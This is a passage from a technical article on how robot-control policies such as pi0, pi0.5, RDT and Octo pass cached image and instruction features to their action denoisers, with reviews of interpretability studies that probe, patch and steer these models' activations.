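X^l &= F_l(X^{l-1}),\\
s^l &= G_l(s^{l-1}, K_l, V_l),\\
a^l &= H_l(a^{l-1}, s^{l-1}, K_l, V_l).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines contain $K_l$ and $V_l$ but not $X^{l-1}$, so at layer 9, for example, the action tokens can read only the prefix's layer-9 keys and values.

This is easy to check in the PyTorch port of pi0 in OpenTau, a robot-learning library from Tensor Auto. Each layer stores its keys and values under its layer number, and the denoising loop reads them using the same number. The port prints a warning that it may not perform as well as the original, but its layers follow the same equations.

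The action expert reads the backbone's keys and values layer by layer, so each of its layers can use only what the backbone has computed by that depth. At layer 1, the keys and values come from image patches and word embeddings that have not yet interacted. If the backbone needs 12 layers to identify the cup the instruction refers to, the action expert can use the result only in layers 13 to 18. RDT's image blocks, by contrast, all attend to the same finished SigLIP features.

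The keys and values also carry only part of the information in the residual stream. For each token, a layer computes 512 key and value numbers from a normalised vector with 2,048 entries, so at least 1,536 independent directions in that vector have no direct effect on the action expert at that layer. They may still affect it at later layers, because the residual stream carries them forward and those layers have different key and value matrices.

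Editing the cache and editing the residual stream are therefore different experiments:

| What the researcher changes | Cached layers affected |
|---|---|
| Keys and values at layer 9 | Layer 9 |
| Prefix residual stream entering layer 9 | Layers 9 to 18 |
| Prefix residual stream after layer 18 | None |

The first edit tests what the action tokens take from one layer. The second also tests the effect of what the backbone later computes from the change. If the second has a large effect and the first has none, the action expert may be using the information only after later layers have processed it.

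### Attention to the instruction

pi0 puts images, text, state and actions into one softmax, which is the arrangement that Liu and colleagues avoided in RDT because image tokens might drown out the text. If an instruction has ten tokens and every attention score is equal, an action token in pi0 gives the instruction about 1.2% of its attention.

The risk differs between RDT and pi0. RDT's image tokens contain nothing about the instruction, so the denoiser has to get it from the text tokens. In pi0, the image tokens attend to the instruction in the backbone, so by the middle layers the cached value vector for a patch showing a red cup can already indicate that this is the cup to pick up. The denoiser could then follow the instruction without its action tokens attending to any text tokens, so low attention to the text tokens is poor evidence that pi0 ignores the instruction.

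### Swapping the cache

If a researcher records pi0 in scenes A and B, then replaces A's cache with B's before denoising starts, pi0 produces the action it would give with B's images and instruction but A's joint angles. The swap doesn't carry over B's joint angles because the prefix never attends to the state token. As with Octo's embedding, this result follows from the architecture, so the swap is a good test of the code.

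To match the result exactly, the researcher also has to copy two things that the cache doesn't contain: the mask that marks which prefix tokens are real, and the number of real tokens, which sets the positions of the state and action tokens. Attention in pi0 depends on the distance between tokens, so a 6-token instruction puts the actions closer to the image tokens than a 12-token one does.

Some cached tokens can't affect the action. According to *pi0 / pi0.5 代码阅读笔记*, a robot that lacks one of the expected cameras supplies a blank image and a mask that marks it as missing. The code still encodes the blank image and stores its keys and values, but no real token attends to them. Padding after the instruction is handled the same way. SGLang lists a public pi0.5 checkpoint for the LIBERO benchmark that expects two real cameras and an empty one. If its cache follows the same layout, a third of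 the image tokens come from the blank image, and a researcher who averages over all the image tokens will include them.

### The last layer's unused outputs

In the equations above, the final action tokens $a^{18}$ depend on $K_{18}$ and $V_{18}$, which are computed from $X^{17}$. No step leading to the action uses $X^{18}$, so the last layer's attention and feed-forward outputs for the prefix tokens can't affect the action chunk, as is also true in Octo's backbone. The state token's final output $s^{18}$ can't affect it either.

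This matches the code in openpi and OpenTau, where the sampling functions keep the cache from the prefix pass and discard the pass's other output. In the denoising loop, both keep only the outputs at the 50 action positions.

In OpenTau, each layer stores its keys and values, then runs attention and the feed-forward network. Layer 18 also runs these last two steps, although their outputs are unused. The matrices for these steps in layer 18 hold about 109 million weights, roughly a third as many as the whole action expert, and account for around 5% of the multiplications in the prefix pass. Skipping the steps in that layer would make pi0 slightly faster without changing its actions.

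pi0 trains only on the flow-matching loss, so these weights also receive no gradient. They should therefore stay close to their original PaliGemma values while the layers below adapt to robot data.

pi0 never uses the backbone's final output to act, although that output is a natural place to apply a single-pass tool in a language model. The last prefix activations that affect pi0's actions are those entering layer 18, and they do so only through that layer's keys and values.

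### The state token

The state token uses the action expert's weights and shares its sequence with the noisy actions, but Black and colleagues gave it its own block so that its keys and values could be cached. This works because the joint angles don't change during denoising and the token can't attend to the actions.

The released pi0 code and OpenTau's port cache keys and values only for the images and the instruction, so they recompute the state token at every denoising step. The result is the same each time, because the flow time enters only the action tokens and the state token attends only to itself and the cache.

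The mask is also exact in practice. The code gives a forbidden token a score of about $-2.4 \times 10^{38}$ instead of $-\infty$, but its exponential is still zero in floating-point arithmetic.

A numerical test can still give misleading results if the model is in training mode. OpenTau's model class applies dropout, which randomly zeroes some layer outputs, at a default rate of 10%. The function that returns one action at a time switches dropout off, but the function that samples a whole chunk does not. Calling the chunk-sampling function directly on a model in training mode would make the state token vary from step to step for reasons unrelated to denoising.

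Caching the state token would need only a small change. The prefix pass already has a slot for tokens that use the action expert's weights, and the sampling code leaves it empty. Putting the state token there would extend the cache from 816 tokens to 817 and leave 50 action tokens in the denoising loop. This would save very little compute, since it removes only one of the loop's 51 tokens.

The state token is useful for interpretability because it gathers information much as Octo's readout token does. By the middle of the network, it may represent far more than joint angles, and what it represents stays fixed for the chunk. But it can't summarize everything the actions depend on, because the action tokens also attend to the prefix directly.

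### pi0-small and the older design

Black and colleagues also trained pi0-small, a 470-million-parameter model that doesn't start from a vision-language model, to measure how much vision-language pretraining helps. Pi0-small encodes the instruction with DistilBERT, a compact language model, and each camera image with a separate small image transformer. Another transformer then combines the results.

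pi0-small's action expert uses cross-attention, with the final outputs of this combined encoder as the conditioning. Every layer of the expert reads the same finished features, as in an ordinary encoder-decoder model. The encoder's last layer therefore matters in pi0-small, because its output is all the expert can read. In pi0, that layer's output is the one part of the prefix's residual stream that the expert can never use.

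The denoising step enters differently as well. pi0 joins an encoding of $\tau$ to each noisy action and passes both through a small network before the first layer. pi0-small uses AdaLN-Zero, a method from image generation that computes a scale $\gamma$, a shift $\beta$ and a gate $g$ from the step. If $f$ is an attention or feed-forward operation and $N$ a normalisation, a layer computes

$$x \leftarrow x + g(\tau)\odot f\big((1+\gamma(\tau))\odot N(x) + \beta(\tau)\big).$$

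The "Zero" means that training starts with all the gates at zero, so each operation initially adds nothing.

Comparing pi0 with pi0-small can't show whether a layer-by-layer cache works better than cross-attention to final features, because the models also differ in size, pretraining, image encoder and how the denoising timestep enters the network.

### How pi0.5 moved the state and the step

pi0.5 changes both inputs. Driess and colleagues describe three ways to give a policy its joint angles: as text, as special tokens, or as continuous numbers passed through a learned projection. The first two round the angles to discrete values. In pi0.5, the state becomes part of the prefix, and OpenTau's port shows the result clearly. Its function for a single denoising step receives the cache, the noisy actions and the time, but no robot state.

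The action expert's sequence contains only action tokens, which change at every denoising step. The whole observation is in the cache and stays fixed across those steps.

The new arrangement makes some experiments harder, however. pi0.5's image and prompt tokens attend to each other, so image tokens can now attend to the joint angles. Changing the angles can therefore alter the cached keys and values of every image patch from the second layer onward. A researcher who wants to change only the robot state has to run the backbone again, and can't attribute the difference in the cache to the state tokens alone. If the model receives rounded angles, a movement too small to change the rounded value has no effect, so estimating the policy's sensitivity to joint angles from such movements would give zero.

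pi0.5 feeds the denoising step into the normalisation layers instead of the input embeddings, which brings it closer to pi0-small. OpenTau's configuration turns on adaptive RMSNorm for the action expert, which scales and shifts the normalised features and gates the output of each operation, as in the formula above. The images and text go through ordinary normalisation, so the backbone still does not depend on the denoising step.

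These scales, shifts and gates depend only on $\tau$, so they change at every denoising step but are the same for every image and instruction. The two public pi0.5 checkpoints that SGLang lists both use ten steps, which gives ten sets of values for a fixed schedule of noise levels. With two normalisations in each of 18 layers, a set has about 110,000 numbers. A researcher can record all ten sets once and reuse them for every observation, which isn't possible for the other step-dependent values in the action expert. The scales, shifts and gates correspond to the step term in Diffusion Policy's FiLM parameters, with no observation term added.

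OpenTau's version also accepts a separate time for each action in the chunk. Actions could then be at different noise levels within a single call, so one step number would not be enough to label the activations. The log would have to include a time for each action token.

### A subtask between the instruction and the action

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, add a stage before the action expert. Given a broad task such as cleaning a bedroom, the model first writes a short subtask, such as picking up a pillow, and then produces actions for that subtask. If $\ell$ is the original task, $\hat\ell$ the subtask, $o$ the observation and $A$ the action chunk, the model factorises as

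$$p(A, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = p(A \mid o, \hat\ell)\;p(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell).$$

The original task doesn't appear in the first factor, so once the subtask is fixed, changing the task from "clean the bedroom" to "put away the laundry" has no effect on the action. This resembles the bottleneck in Octo, except that a person can read the subtask and replace it. The images bypass this bottleneck and reach the action expert through the cache.

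The model generates subtasks less often than action chunks, so the subtask is another fixed value, and it can last for several chunks. Generating subtasks also makes the backbone's last layer matter again, though not through the cache. The model generates the subtask's words from $X^{18}$, and those words become input to the next prefix pass. A change in layer 18 could therefore change the action by turning "pick up the plate" into "pick up the cup".

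In openpi, Physical Intelligence supports only the flow-matching head for pi0.5. A researcher using that code supplies the text and gets actions, so the final outputs remain unused there.

Later variants keep the split between a fixed prefix and a changing action expert. OpenTau's port of pi0.6 replaces PaliGemma's language model with the newer Gemma 3. It keeps ordinary normalisation in that backbone and uses adaptive normalisation in the expert. Gemma 3 limits attention in some layers to a window of nearby tokens, so finding out what an action token can attend to requires checking each layer's mask. Another OpenTau model, based on a memory design called MEM, adds earlier images and a sequence of robot states to the conditioning, which should still be fixed while the policy denoises one chunk.

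### Keeping action gradients out of the backbone

The cached keys and values carry information from the PaliGemma backbone to the action expert. During ordinary training, gradients from the flow-matching loss update the action expert and also flow back through the keys and values to update PaliGemma. Driess and colleagues argue that this damages the pretrained model because the action expert's early gradients reflect its randomly initialized weights.

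A model with two weights shows how this can happen. The backbone turns an input of 1 into a value $w$, the action expert outputs $u\,w$, and the correct action is 1. Suppose pretraining has set $w = 1$ and the expert starts at $u = -0.5$. Changing $u$ to 1 would give the correct action without changing the backbone. But if both weights follow the gradient of the squared error in small steps, $w$ falls to 0.87 while $u$ is negative, then rises and settles at 1.20 with $u = 0.83$. The action is correct, but the backbone has changed by 20% only because of where the expert started, and anything else that relied on $w = 1$ is now wrong.

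Knowledge insulation blocks this route. Write $\text{sg}$ for an operation that returns its input unchanged but stops gradients from flowing back through it. The action tokens' attention becomes

$$\text{out} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q\,[\text{sg}(K_l);\,K_A]^\top}{\sqrt d} + M\right)[\text{sg}(V_l);\,V_A],$$

where $Q$, $K_A$ and $V_A$ come from the action expert and $M$ is the mask. The prefix affects the expert only through $K_l$ and $V_l$, so stopping the gradient at those two places in every layer is enough to protect the entire backbone.

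The backbone still has to learn about robots, and for that it gets a different training signal. A tokenizer called FAST compresses each action chunk into a short series of discrete tokens, using a cosine transform, rounding and a text-compression method. The backbone learns to predict these tokens as it would predict words, alongside ordinary image-and-text tasks. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{tokens}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}},$$

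where $\alpha$ sets the balance. With the gradient stopped, the first term trains the backbone and the second trains the action expert. The mask has to keep the expert from attending to the FAST tokens, since they encode the very actions that the expert is learning to produce. When the robot runs, the policy skips the FAST tokens and uses only the expert.

Driess and colleagues compare the alternatives on real robots and in simulation. In one example, the instruction was to put a spoon in a bin, but the model trained with the original pi0 recipe grasped a piece of trash instead. A version of pi0 that generates FAST tokens directly eventually put the spoon in the bin, but such a model needs about 750 ms to produce one second of movement. The insulated model completed the task and kept the fast action expert. This single example doesn't show how often the failure occurs, but they conclude from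 their experiments that the original recipe harms both instruction following and training speed.

*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* describes the loss of instruction following as "presumably due to gradient interference". Its full recipe stops the gradient from the action expert to the vision-language backbone, but it also adds FAST tokens and image-and-text data, either of which could help without the stopped gradient. An advantage for the full recipe over the original pi0 therefore doesn't measure what the stopped gradient contributes. The cleanest test is to train two models with identical data and losses, and stop the gradient in only one.

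Freezing the backbone would protect it further, but Driess and colleagues report 0% success with a frozen backbone. They conclude that vision-language models don't learn good enough features for robot control from their pretraining. That may be too general, since RDT works with two frozen encoders. RDT trains the matrices that compute keys and values from the frozen features, so it can learn which parts of them to use. Freezing pi0's backbone also freezes its key and value matrices, so the action expert gets only the 512 numbers per token and layer that PaliGemma learned to compute for its pretraining tasks. Giving the expert its own trainable key and value matrices on top of a frozen PaliGemma would show whether the failure came from the features or from the expert's access to them.

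Stopping the gradient doesn't change how the forward pass is computed, so an insulated model has the same fixed and changing parts as pi0. But training in pi0 shapes the cached keys and values to help the action expert denoise, while training in an insulated model shapes them to help predict words and FAST tokens, and the action expert learns to use them. A feature that a probe finds in the insulated backbone may therefore serve only text prediction.

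## The four designs side by side

All four policies encode their images once per action chunk and process the noisy actions again at every denoising step. They differ in how the image features get from the encoder to the denoiser. The Diffusion Policy column describes the convolutional version.

| Component | Diffusion Policy | Octo | RDT | pi0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Once per chunk | Once per chunk | Once per chunk | Once per chunk |
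| Language encoder | None | Once per episode | Once per episode | Once per chunk |
| Fusion of images and language | None | Once per chunk | Every step, new result | Once per chunk |
| Robot state, first embedding | Once per chunk | None | Once per chunk | Every step, same result |
| Step index | Every step, new result | Every step, new result | Every step, new result | Every step, new result |
| Conditioning parameters or projections | Every step, new result | Every step, same result | Every step, same result | Once per chunk |
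| Action features | Every step, new result | Every step, new result | Every step, new result | Every step, new result |

The row for conditioning parameters or projections covers the last numbers each policy computes from the conditioning before applying them to the noisy actions. These are the FiLM scales and shifts in Diffusion Policy, the product $W_e e$ in the first layer of Octo's head, and the attention keys and values in RDT and pi0.

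In Octo and RDT, T5 processes only the instruction, so its output can be reused for a whole episode. pi0 has no separate language encoder, and its backbone has to process the instruction again for every new set of images.

The robot-state row covers only the state's first embedding. D-Robotics' *rdt runner* computes RDT's state token before the denoising loop, but inside the loop the token changes with each step, while pi0's state token stays fixed throughout.

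### How many numbers reach the denoiser

The size of the conditioning interface depends on the configuration, so each figure here belongs to a particular one.

- Diffusion Policy passes 132 numbers for Push-T in LeRobot's *backup wip*. A configuration from Columbia University for Tool Hang without images uses 53 numbers at each of two time steps, or 106.
- Octo passes 768 numbers in the larger model. The smaller one passes 384, the standard width of the ViT-S image transformer, which Hugging Face's *Octo Small* gives as its equivalent in size.
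- RDT passes 4,374 image tokens of 2,048 numbers each, or 8,957,952 numbers. A 20-token instruction adds 40,960 and the robot state 2,048.
- pi0 passes a key and a value of 256 numbers each at 18 layers, which makes 9,216 numbers per prefix token. With 816 tokens, the cache holds 7,520,256 numbers. The robot state adds a vector of 32.

RDT's image-token count matches its released settings. The configuration from D-Robotics specifies two frames and three cameras, and the SigLIP version on Liu and colleagues' model card produces 729 patches per image. RDT's model class instead defaults to a width of 1,152 and 4,096 image tokens. Multiplying these defaults gives 4.7 million numbers, about half the correct figure.

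pi0's 816 positions, which include the 48 that the Hugging Face copy of the code reserves for text, are a maximum. A robot with two cameras and a ten-token instruction fills 522 of them, or 4.8 million numbers, and the mask hides the rest.

These totals are a poor measure of how much information about the scene the denoiser receives. RDT's six images contain about 2.7 million colour values before encoding, and the interface has more than three numbers for each. pi0's three images contain about 450,000, and their part of the cache has nearly 16 numbers for each. The encoders rearrange what the cameras recorded into a form that is easier to use, with a lot of repetition, but they can't add information about the scene.

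The totals also depend on whether one counts before or after the key and value projections. RDT's denoiser turns each image token into a key and a value in each of 14 blocks, which makes 57,344 numbers per token and about 251 million for all six images, 33 times the size of pi0's cache. Before those projections, RDT's interface has about nine million numbers and is only about a fifth larger than pi0's. Neither ratio measures a difference in information, because the 251 million numbers are all computed from those nine million.

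The denoiser may not use all the information it receives. Liu and colleagues gave every RDT block both image and text tokens. This let each block access more of the conditioning input without making that input larger, but the policy poured the right amount of water less often.

A small interface sets a firm upper limit on how much scene information can influence the action. If a detail isn't encoded in Octo's 768 numbers, it can't affect the action. Even when a large interface includes a detail, that detail may not affect the action.

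The size of the interface matters for storage. At 16-bit precision, the interface for one chunk takes about 1.5 kilobytes in the larger Octo model, 15 megabytes in pi0 and 18 megabytes in RDT. For 40,000 chunks, the totals are about 60 megabytes for Octo, 600 gigabytes for pi0 and 720 gigabytes for RDT. Saving SigLIP's image features before RDT's adaptor widens them from 1,152 to 2,048 numbers would cut RDT's total by almost half. Rerunning the adaptor would then reproduce the wider features.

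### Where the instruction meets the image

Octo and pi0 combine images with the instruction before denoising starts, while RDT combines them inside the denoiser at every step. pi0 can also do some of this combining during denoising, because its action tokens attend to image and text tokens separately, but its backbone has usually already had many layers to connect the two.

This difference matters when a researcher wants to change "pick up the red cup" to "pick up the blue cup" and keep the image the same. In RDT, the researcher only has to replace the text input. The model code gives text and image tokens separate position embeddings, so unlike in pi0, a longer or shorter instruction doesn't change the position of any image or action token.

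RDT's instruction embeddings can be swapped cleanly only as a full set. T5's tokens attend to each other before they reach RDT, so the vector for "cup" may already encode that the cup is red. Replacing only the vector for "red" with one for "blue" could leave the denoiser with a "cup" vector that still encodes the old colour.

A researcher can replace the text tokens' entries in pi0's cache, but from layer 2 onward the image entries may still carry information from the old instruction.

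Replacing only the 48 text positions updates 442,368 numbers. Rerunning the backbone with the new instruction can change those plus the image entries at 17 layers, about 7.1 million numbers in total. The partial replacement therefore leaves about 94% of the numbers that could change at their old values.

If the robot still reaches for the red cup after this replacement, the text tokens may have little effect on the action, or the image tokens may still be directing it to the red cup. The reverse swap, which keeps the old text entries and takes the image entries from a run with the new instruction and the same picture, helps distinguish these explanations. If the robot now reaches for the blue cup, the image entries determined which cup it chose. However, both mixed caches combine entries that never occurred together in training, so a clumsy or aimless movement would be hard to interpret.

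To test how a new instruction affects pi0 in normal operation, a researcher has to rerun the backbone and use the whole new cache.

Because RDT keeps its image and text tokens separate, a probe on the image tokens can't identify which cup the instruction names, and a probe on the text tokens can't locate that cup. In Octo and pi0, a probe on fixed activations could locate the named cup.

### How much of the model repeats

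Octo repeats the least computation across denoising steps. Its action head would have about 0.4 million weights if it consisted of three plain layers of width 256 plus an input and an output layer, or about 1.8 million if each of the three layers widened fourfold inside, as residual blocks often do. The larger estimate is about 2% of the 93-million-parameter model. The action expert that pi0 runs at every step has 300 million of its 3.3 billion parameters, or 9%, according to Black and colleagues.

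Diffusion Policy runs its image encoder once and its whole U-Net at every denoising step. In the sizes Chi and colleagues give for most simulated tasks, the U-Net has 256 million of about 278 million parameters, or 92%. The U-Net for real robots is smaller and has about 75% of the parameters.

At each denoising step, RDT reruns its entire 1.2-billion-parameter transformer, apart from small adaptors that run before the loop. That is nearly 100% of RDT's parameter count, which excludes its frozen encoders, whereas pi0's count includes its image encoder and language model. RDT's T5-XXL encoder has nearly five billion parameters and its version of SigLIP about 400 million. With these encoders included, RDT reruns roughly a fifth of its parameters, about twice pi0's share.

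RDT and Diffusion Policy recompute some results that are the same at every denoising step. In RDT, about 235 million weights, or 19% of the transformer, compute cross-attention keys and values from fixed tokens at each of the five steps. In LeRobot's Push-T configuration of Diffusion Policy, about 3.8 million weights (132 × 28,672) multiply the observation vector at each step, which is about 1.5% of a 256-million-parameter U-Net.

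For recording activations, parameter counts matter less than the number of values that change. Taking the output of each layer or block once per denoising step gives these totals per chunk:

- Octo's head has 3 layers of width 256 and runs 20 times, which gives 15,360 numbers.
- The 12 blocks of Diffusion Policy's U-Net output 81,920 numbers per step in LeRobot's configuration. Ten steps give about 0.8 million and 100 steps about 8.2 million.
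- pi0 has 50 action tokens of width 1,024 in 18 layers. Over ten steps, they give about 9.2 million numbers.
- RDT has 67 tokens of width 2,048 in 28 blocks. Over five steps, they give about 19.2 million numbers.

RDT has the most activations that change during denoising, although it uses the fewest denoising steps. pi0's prefix produces about 30 million activations in its single pass, so roughly three quarters of the activations in its transformer stay fixed while it denoises an action chunk. Octo's backbone produces about six million activations, nearly 400 times as many as its head.

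These ratios don't measure how much each part contributes to the action, since Octo's small head still determines which of several possible movements the robot makes.

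## Analysing the parts that run once

pi0's backbone computes one activation vector per token at each layer from a set of images and an instruction, just as a language model does from a sentence. Running 1,000 observations through it gives 1,000 vectors at each layer and token position, and none of them needs a label for the denoising step or the starting noise. The same is true of Diffusion Policy's image features, Octo's backbone, and RDT's encoders and adaptors.

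Because these components run once, their data has the right shape for single-pass tools, but the tools' other assumptions may not hold. A language model's last layer produces its answer, whereas a robot policy's backbone produces numbers for the denoiser to use. A backbone activation can influence the action only by changing those numbers, so any tool that treats a network's output as its behaviour needs to be re-examined before it is used on a backbone.

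Robot data is also more repetitive than text. The scene is often nearly the same in two calls half a second apart, so whole episodes should be held out for testing.

### Reading properties with probes

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on pi0, pi0.5, pi0-FAST and OpenVLA. The last two generate actions one token at a time, without a denoising loop. In all four models, the probes used token-averaged activations from the backbone and left out the action expert.

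The probes recovered the gripper's position with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) between 0.81 and 1.00, and its orientation with an $R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.99. They predicted the robot's next movements less well, and that score fell by about a third from simulated to real-robot data. pi0.5 had the best average score on continuous quantities. In its usual configuration, pi0.5's prefix already contains the robot state, so some of this advantage may come from probes recovering information that was given as input. pi0's prefix has no robot state, so its probes must get the gripper's position and orientation from the images.

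Movements can score lower even when the backbone represents the task well. In the one-number policy, where demonstrations contain $+1$ and $-1$ equally often, the best prediction from the observation is 0, so $R^2$ is 0 even if the backbone represents the scene perfectly. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the real-robot data, whose actions are noisier and more varied.

A probe can also detect information that the denoiser never receives. Suppose Octo's embedding had two entries, $a$ and $b$, and the diffusion head used only their sum. A probe could recover the difference $a - b$ perfectly, but changing the embedding from $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ would change that difference without changing the action. Octo's real embedding can also change in many directions without affecting the action. Training the probe on $W_e e$, the 256 numbers that the head computes from the embedding,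 avoids this problem.

In pi0, the equivalent is to train a probe on the 512 key and value numbers that each token has at each layer. If a property is readable in the residual stream at layer 9 but not in that layer's keys and values, it may still reach the action expert through a later layer's keys and values. The denoiser may not use every property that reaches it, and testing whether it uses one requires changing that property and observing how the robot's actions change.

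### Does the robot use the instruction?

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained a linear probe to classify prompts from the activations of pi0.5's backbone, and it was 99.3% accurate. This is expected because the prompt is one of the backbone's inputs. They also blanked the instruction and measured how often several policies still completed the task on LIBERO.

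| Policy | LIBERO tasks | Correct instruction | Blank instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | Objects | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| pi0.5 | Goals | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| pi0.5 | Spatial relations | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| pi0.5 | Long tasks | 86.4% | 56.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Objects | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goals | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| SmolVLA | Objects | 89.2% | 0.0% |

The ten goal tasks share one scene, so the images can't show which task the user wants. A policy that picked one of the ten at random and always completed it would score 10%, close to what pi0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT scored without an instruction. On the object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well without the instruction. Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies rely on language mainly when the scene leaves the goal unclear.

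The pi0.5 and SmolVLA figures come from 500 episodes each, but these episodes cover only ten starting layouts, one per task, each repeated 50 times. The figures are therefore precise for those ten layouts but less informative about new ones.

A blank prompt is also unfamiliar input. SmolVLA failed with an empty prompt, a one-token prompt and an irrelevant one, which could mean that it relies heavily on the instruction or that unusual text disrupts it. Naming the wrong object is a better test because the instruction is still a normal sentence. GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's policy for humanoid robots, still completed the original object task in 50% of episodes when the instruction named something else. Its success rate on the goal tasks fell from 97% to zero.

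When instructed not to do a task, pi0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 episodes. This shows that pi0.5 ignored the negation, though it may well have used the words that named the task. A probe that separates "do not pick up the bowl" from "pick up the bowl" would detect a difference with no visible effect on the robot.

### Putting the instruction back

Patching can test which activations carry the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced pi0.5's instruction with a string of function words that had the same number of tokens, so no other token changed position. They then edited the activations at the instruction positions in one backbone layer and counted successes on the ten goal tasks.

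| Prompt and edit | Successes in 150 episodes |
|---|---|
| True instruction, no edit | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, with activations from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, plus one direction for the true task | 113 |
| Filler, plus a random direction of equal size | 6 |
| Filler, plus another task's edit | 2 |

The patched activations were averages over three earlier runs with the true instruction in the same scene. They restored almost all of the lost success, and a random direction did not, so the effect does not come from just any disturbance. This is good evidence that pi0.5 uses the information in those activations. The patch supplied a goal where the prompt gave none, so the experiment does not show whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

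The edits worked at layers 2 and 5 (counting from 0), after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had found no effect. Editing the output of layer 2 leaves the cached keys and values of the first three layers unchanged, so the action expert evidently doesn't need the true instruction in those layers.

Grant and colleagues take the failures at layers 9 and 13 as a sign that the backbone reads the instruction early. By layer 9, the image tokens have already attended to the filler, and patching only the text positions can't correct them. The failures could also occur because a late edit changes fewer cached layers. Patching the image and text positions together at layer 9 could separate these explanations. Success would mean that the image tokens had been carrying the goal.

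Similar edits restored the goal in SmolVLA, GR00T and X-VLA (a smaller flow-matching policy). In X-VLA, information from the instruction spreads into the image tokens, so the edit had to cover both the instruction and image tokens. In OpenVLA-OFT, editing the whole sequence gave 8 successes in 30, compared with 6 with the filler alone.

A broader test on pi0.5 is harder to interpret. Grant and colleagues blanked the prompt and replaced the activations in all backbone layers with those recorded in a successful run. Success on the goal tasks rose from 6% to 80%, with 50 episodes in each condition. But the recorded activations included those for the images as well as the text, so the increase can't be attributed to the instruction alone.

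### Steering a policy that writes action tokens

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered robots through single neurons. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward network adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation $f_i$:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,w_i.$$

They projected each vector $w_i$ onto the model's output vocabulary to see which words it makes more likely. They then grouped neurons whose words suggested an idea such as "fast" or "up", and set those neurons' activations to a constant while the policy ran.

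In simulation with OpenVLA, groups of 10 or 20 "fast" neurons produced about 28% more gripper movement on average than the "slow" groups. For "up", editing neurons in all layers produced a mean upward displacement of 0.098, compared with 0.086 for late layers only and 0.007 for early layers only.

The abstract names pi0 as the second model, but the robot experiments used pi0-FAST. Over ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons gave the lowest trajectories, while steering the "high" neurons had little effect. In the speed test, the robot executed only the unmodified policy's actions while the steered versions made predictions alongside it. Steering the "slow" neurons reduced the predicted movement, but the test doesn't show how the robot would have behaved if it had executed those predictions.

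OpenVLA and pi0-FAST produce their actions from the output of the backbone's last layer, so edits to late layers affect the action directly. In pi0, a late edit can change only the few cached layers that remain, and the last layer's output can't affect the action. The finding that late layers matter most might therefore not hold in pi0.

Buurmeijer and colleagues directly tested the transfer when they used neuron steering as a baseline on pi0.5. They compared it with rewording the prompt and with their own method, a linear controller. The wine bottle row covers 100 simulated trials, and the other rows cover 50 trials each on a real robot.

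| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | New prompt | Neuron steering | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp wine bottle at the base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose banana over metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose glass bowl over plastic | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Neuron steering helped on three tasks and backfired on the wine bottle. It can influence a flow-matching policy, then, but not dependably.

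### Steering with a probe's direction

The linear controller starts from a probe that predicts a feature as $\hat\xi = w^\top \bar x + b$, where $\bar x$ is the average of the backbone's token activations at one layer. If the prediction is too low, the controller adds the same vector to every token:

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

This is the smallest change that raises the prediction to the target $\xi_{\min}$. For example, with $w = (2, 0)$, a prediction of 1 and a target of 3, the change is $(1, 0)$ and the new prediction is exactly 3. The closed-loop trials matter because the formula guarantees only the probe's output, not the robot's behavior.

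Those trials show that the backbone's fixed activations can determine which object pi0.5 grasps and how. The comparison with prompting slightly favours the controller, because Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted its probes on labelled runs of the unmodified policy.

They also perturbed one layer at a time in pi0 and found that later layers had less effect on the action. They suggest that activations grow with depth, which makes a fixed perturbation relatively smaller. Another reason is that perturbing a later layer affects fewer of the layers in pi0's cache. Counting from 0, perturbing the output of layer 9 can affect eight cached layers, while perturbing the output of layer 16 can affect only one.

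Khayatan and colleagues got much weaker results from linear steering of the backbone. They tried to change speed and vertical movement in pi0.5 and SmolVLA, using shifts based on either the difference between two group averages or a regression like the one above. Often the feature didn't change, or it changed in the same direction whether they tried to raise or lower it.

The paper's own method, DiMaS, edits the action expert. It collects activations at one layer and labels each by the speed of the resulting action. The slowest and fastest quarters form two groups, and a procedure called optimal transport pairs members of one group with nearby members of the other. At run time, DiMaS finds the stored activation closest to the current one and moves the current one halfway towards the stored activation's partner. It uses a separate map for each of the ten denoising steps. On LIBERO's long tasks,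 this slowed the robot, but the success rate fell from 96% to 90%.

The two papers could both be right if the backbone determines what to do and the action expert determines how to move. Results from SmolVLA partly support this. A linear classifier separated fast from slow movements with at most 87% accuracy in the backbone and over 93% in the deeper layers of the action expert, even at the first denoising step. But Buurmeijer and colleagues controlled how high pi0.5 lifted objects by editing only the backbone, so the backbone must also affect how the robot moves. The studies differ in their features, their rules for when to apply the shift and the runs they used to fit it. Running both methods on the same pi0.5 checkpoint with the same target would be more conclusive than either result.

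Before applying any of these findings to another policy, it helps to check where the edit went.

| Experiment | Policy | Edited activations | During denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Häon and colleagues, neuron steering | OpenVLA, pi0-FAST | Backbone feed-forward neurons | No denoising |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues, linear controller | pi0.5 | Backbone residual stream | Fixed |
| Grant and colleagues, restored instruction | pi0.5 | Backbone instruction tokens, one layer | Fixed |
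| Grant and colleagues, replayed task | pi0.5 | Last two layers of the action expert | Changing |
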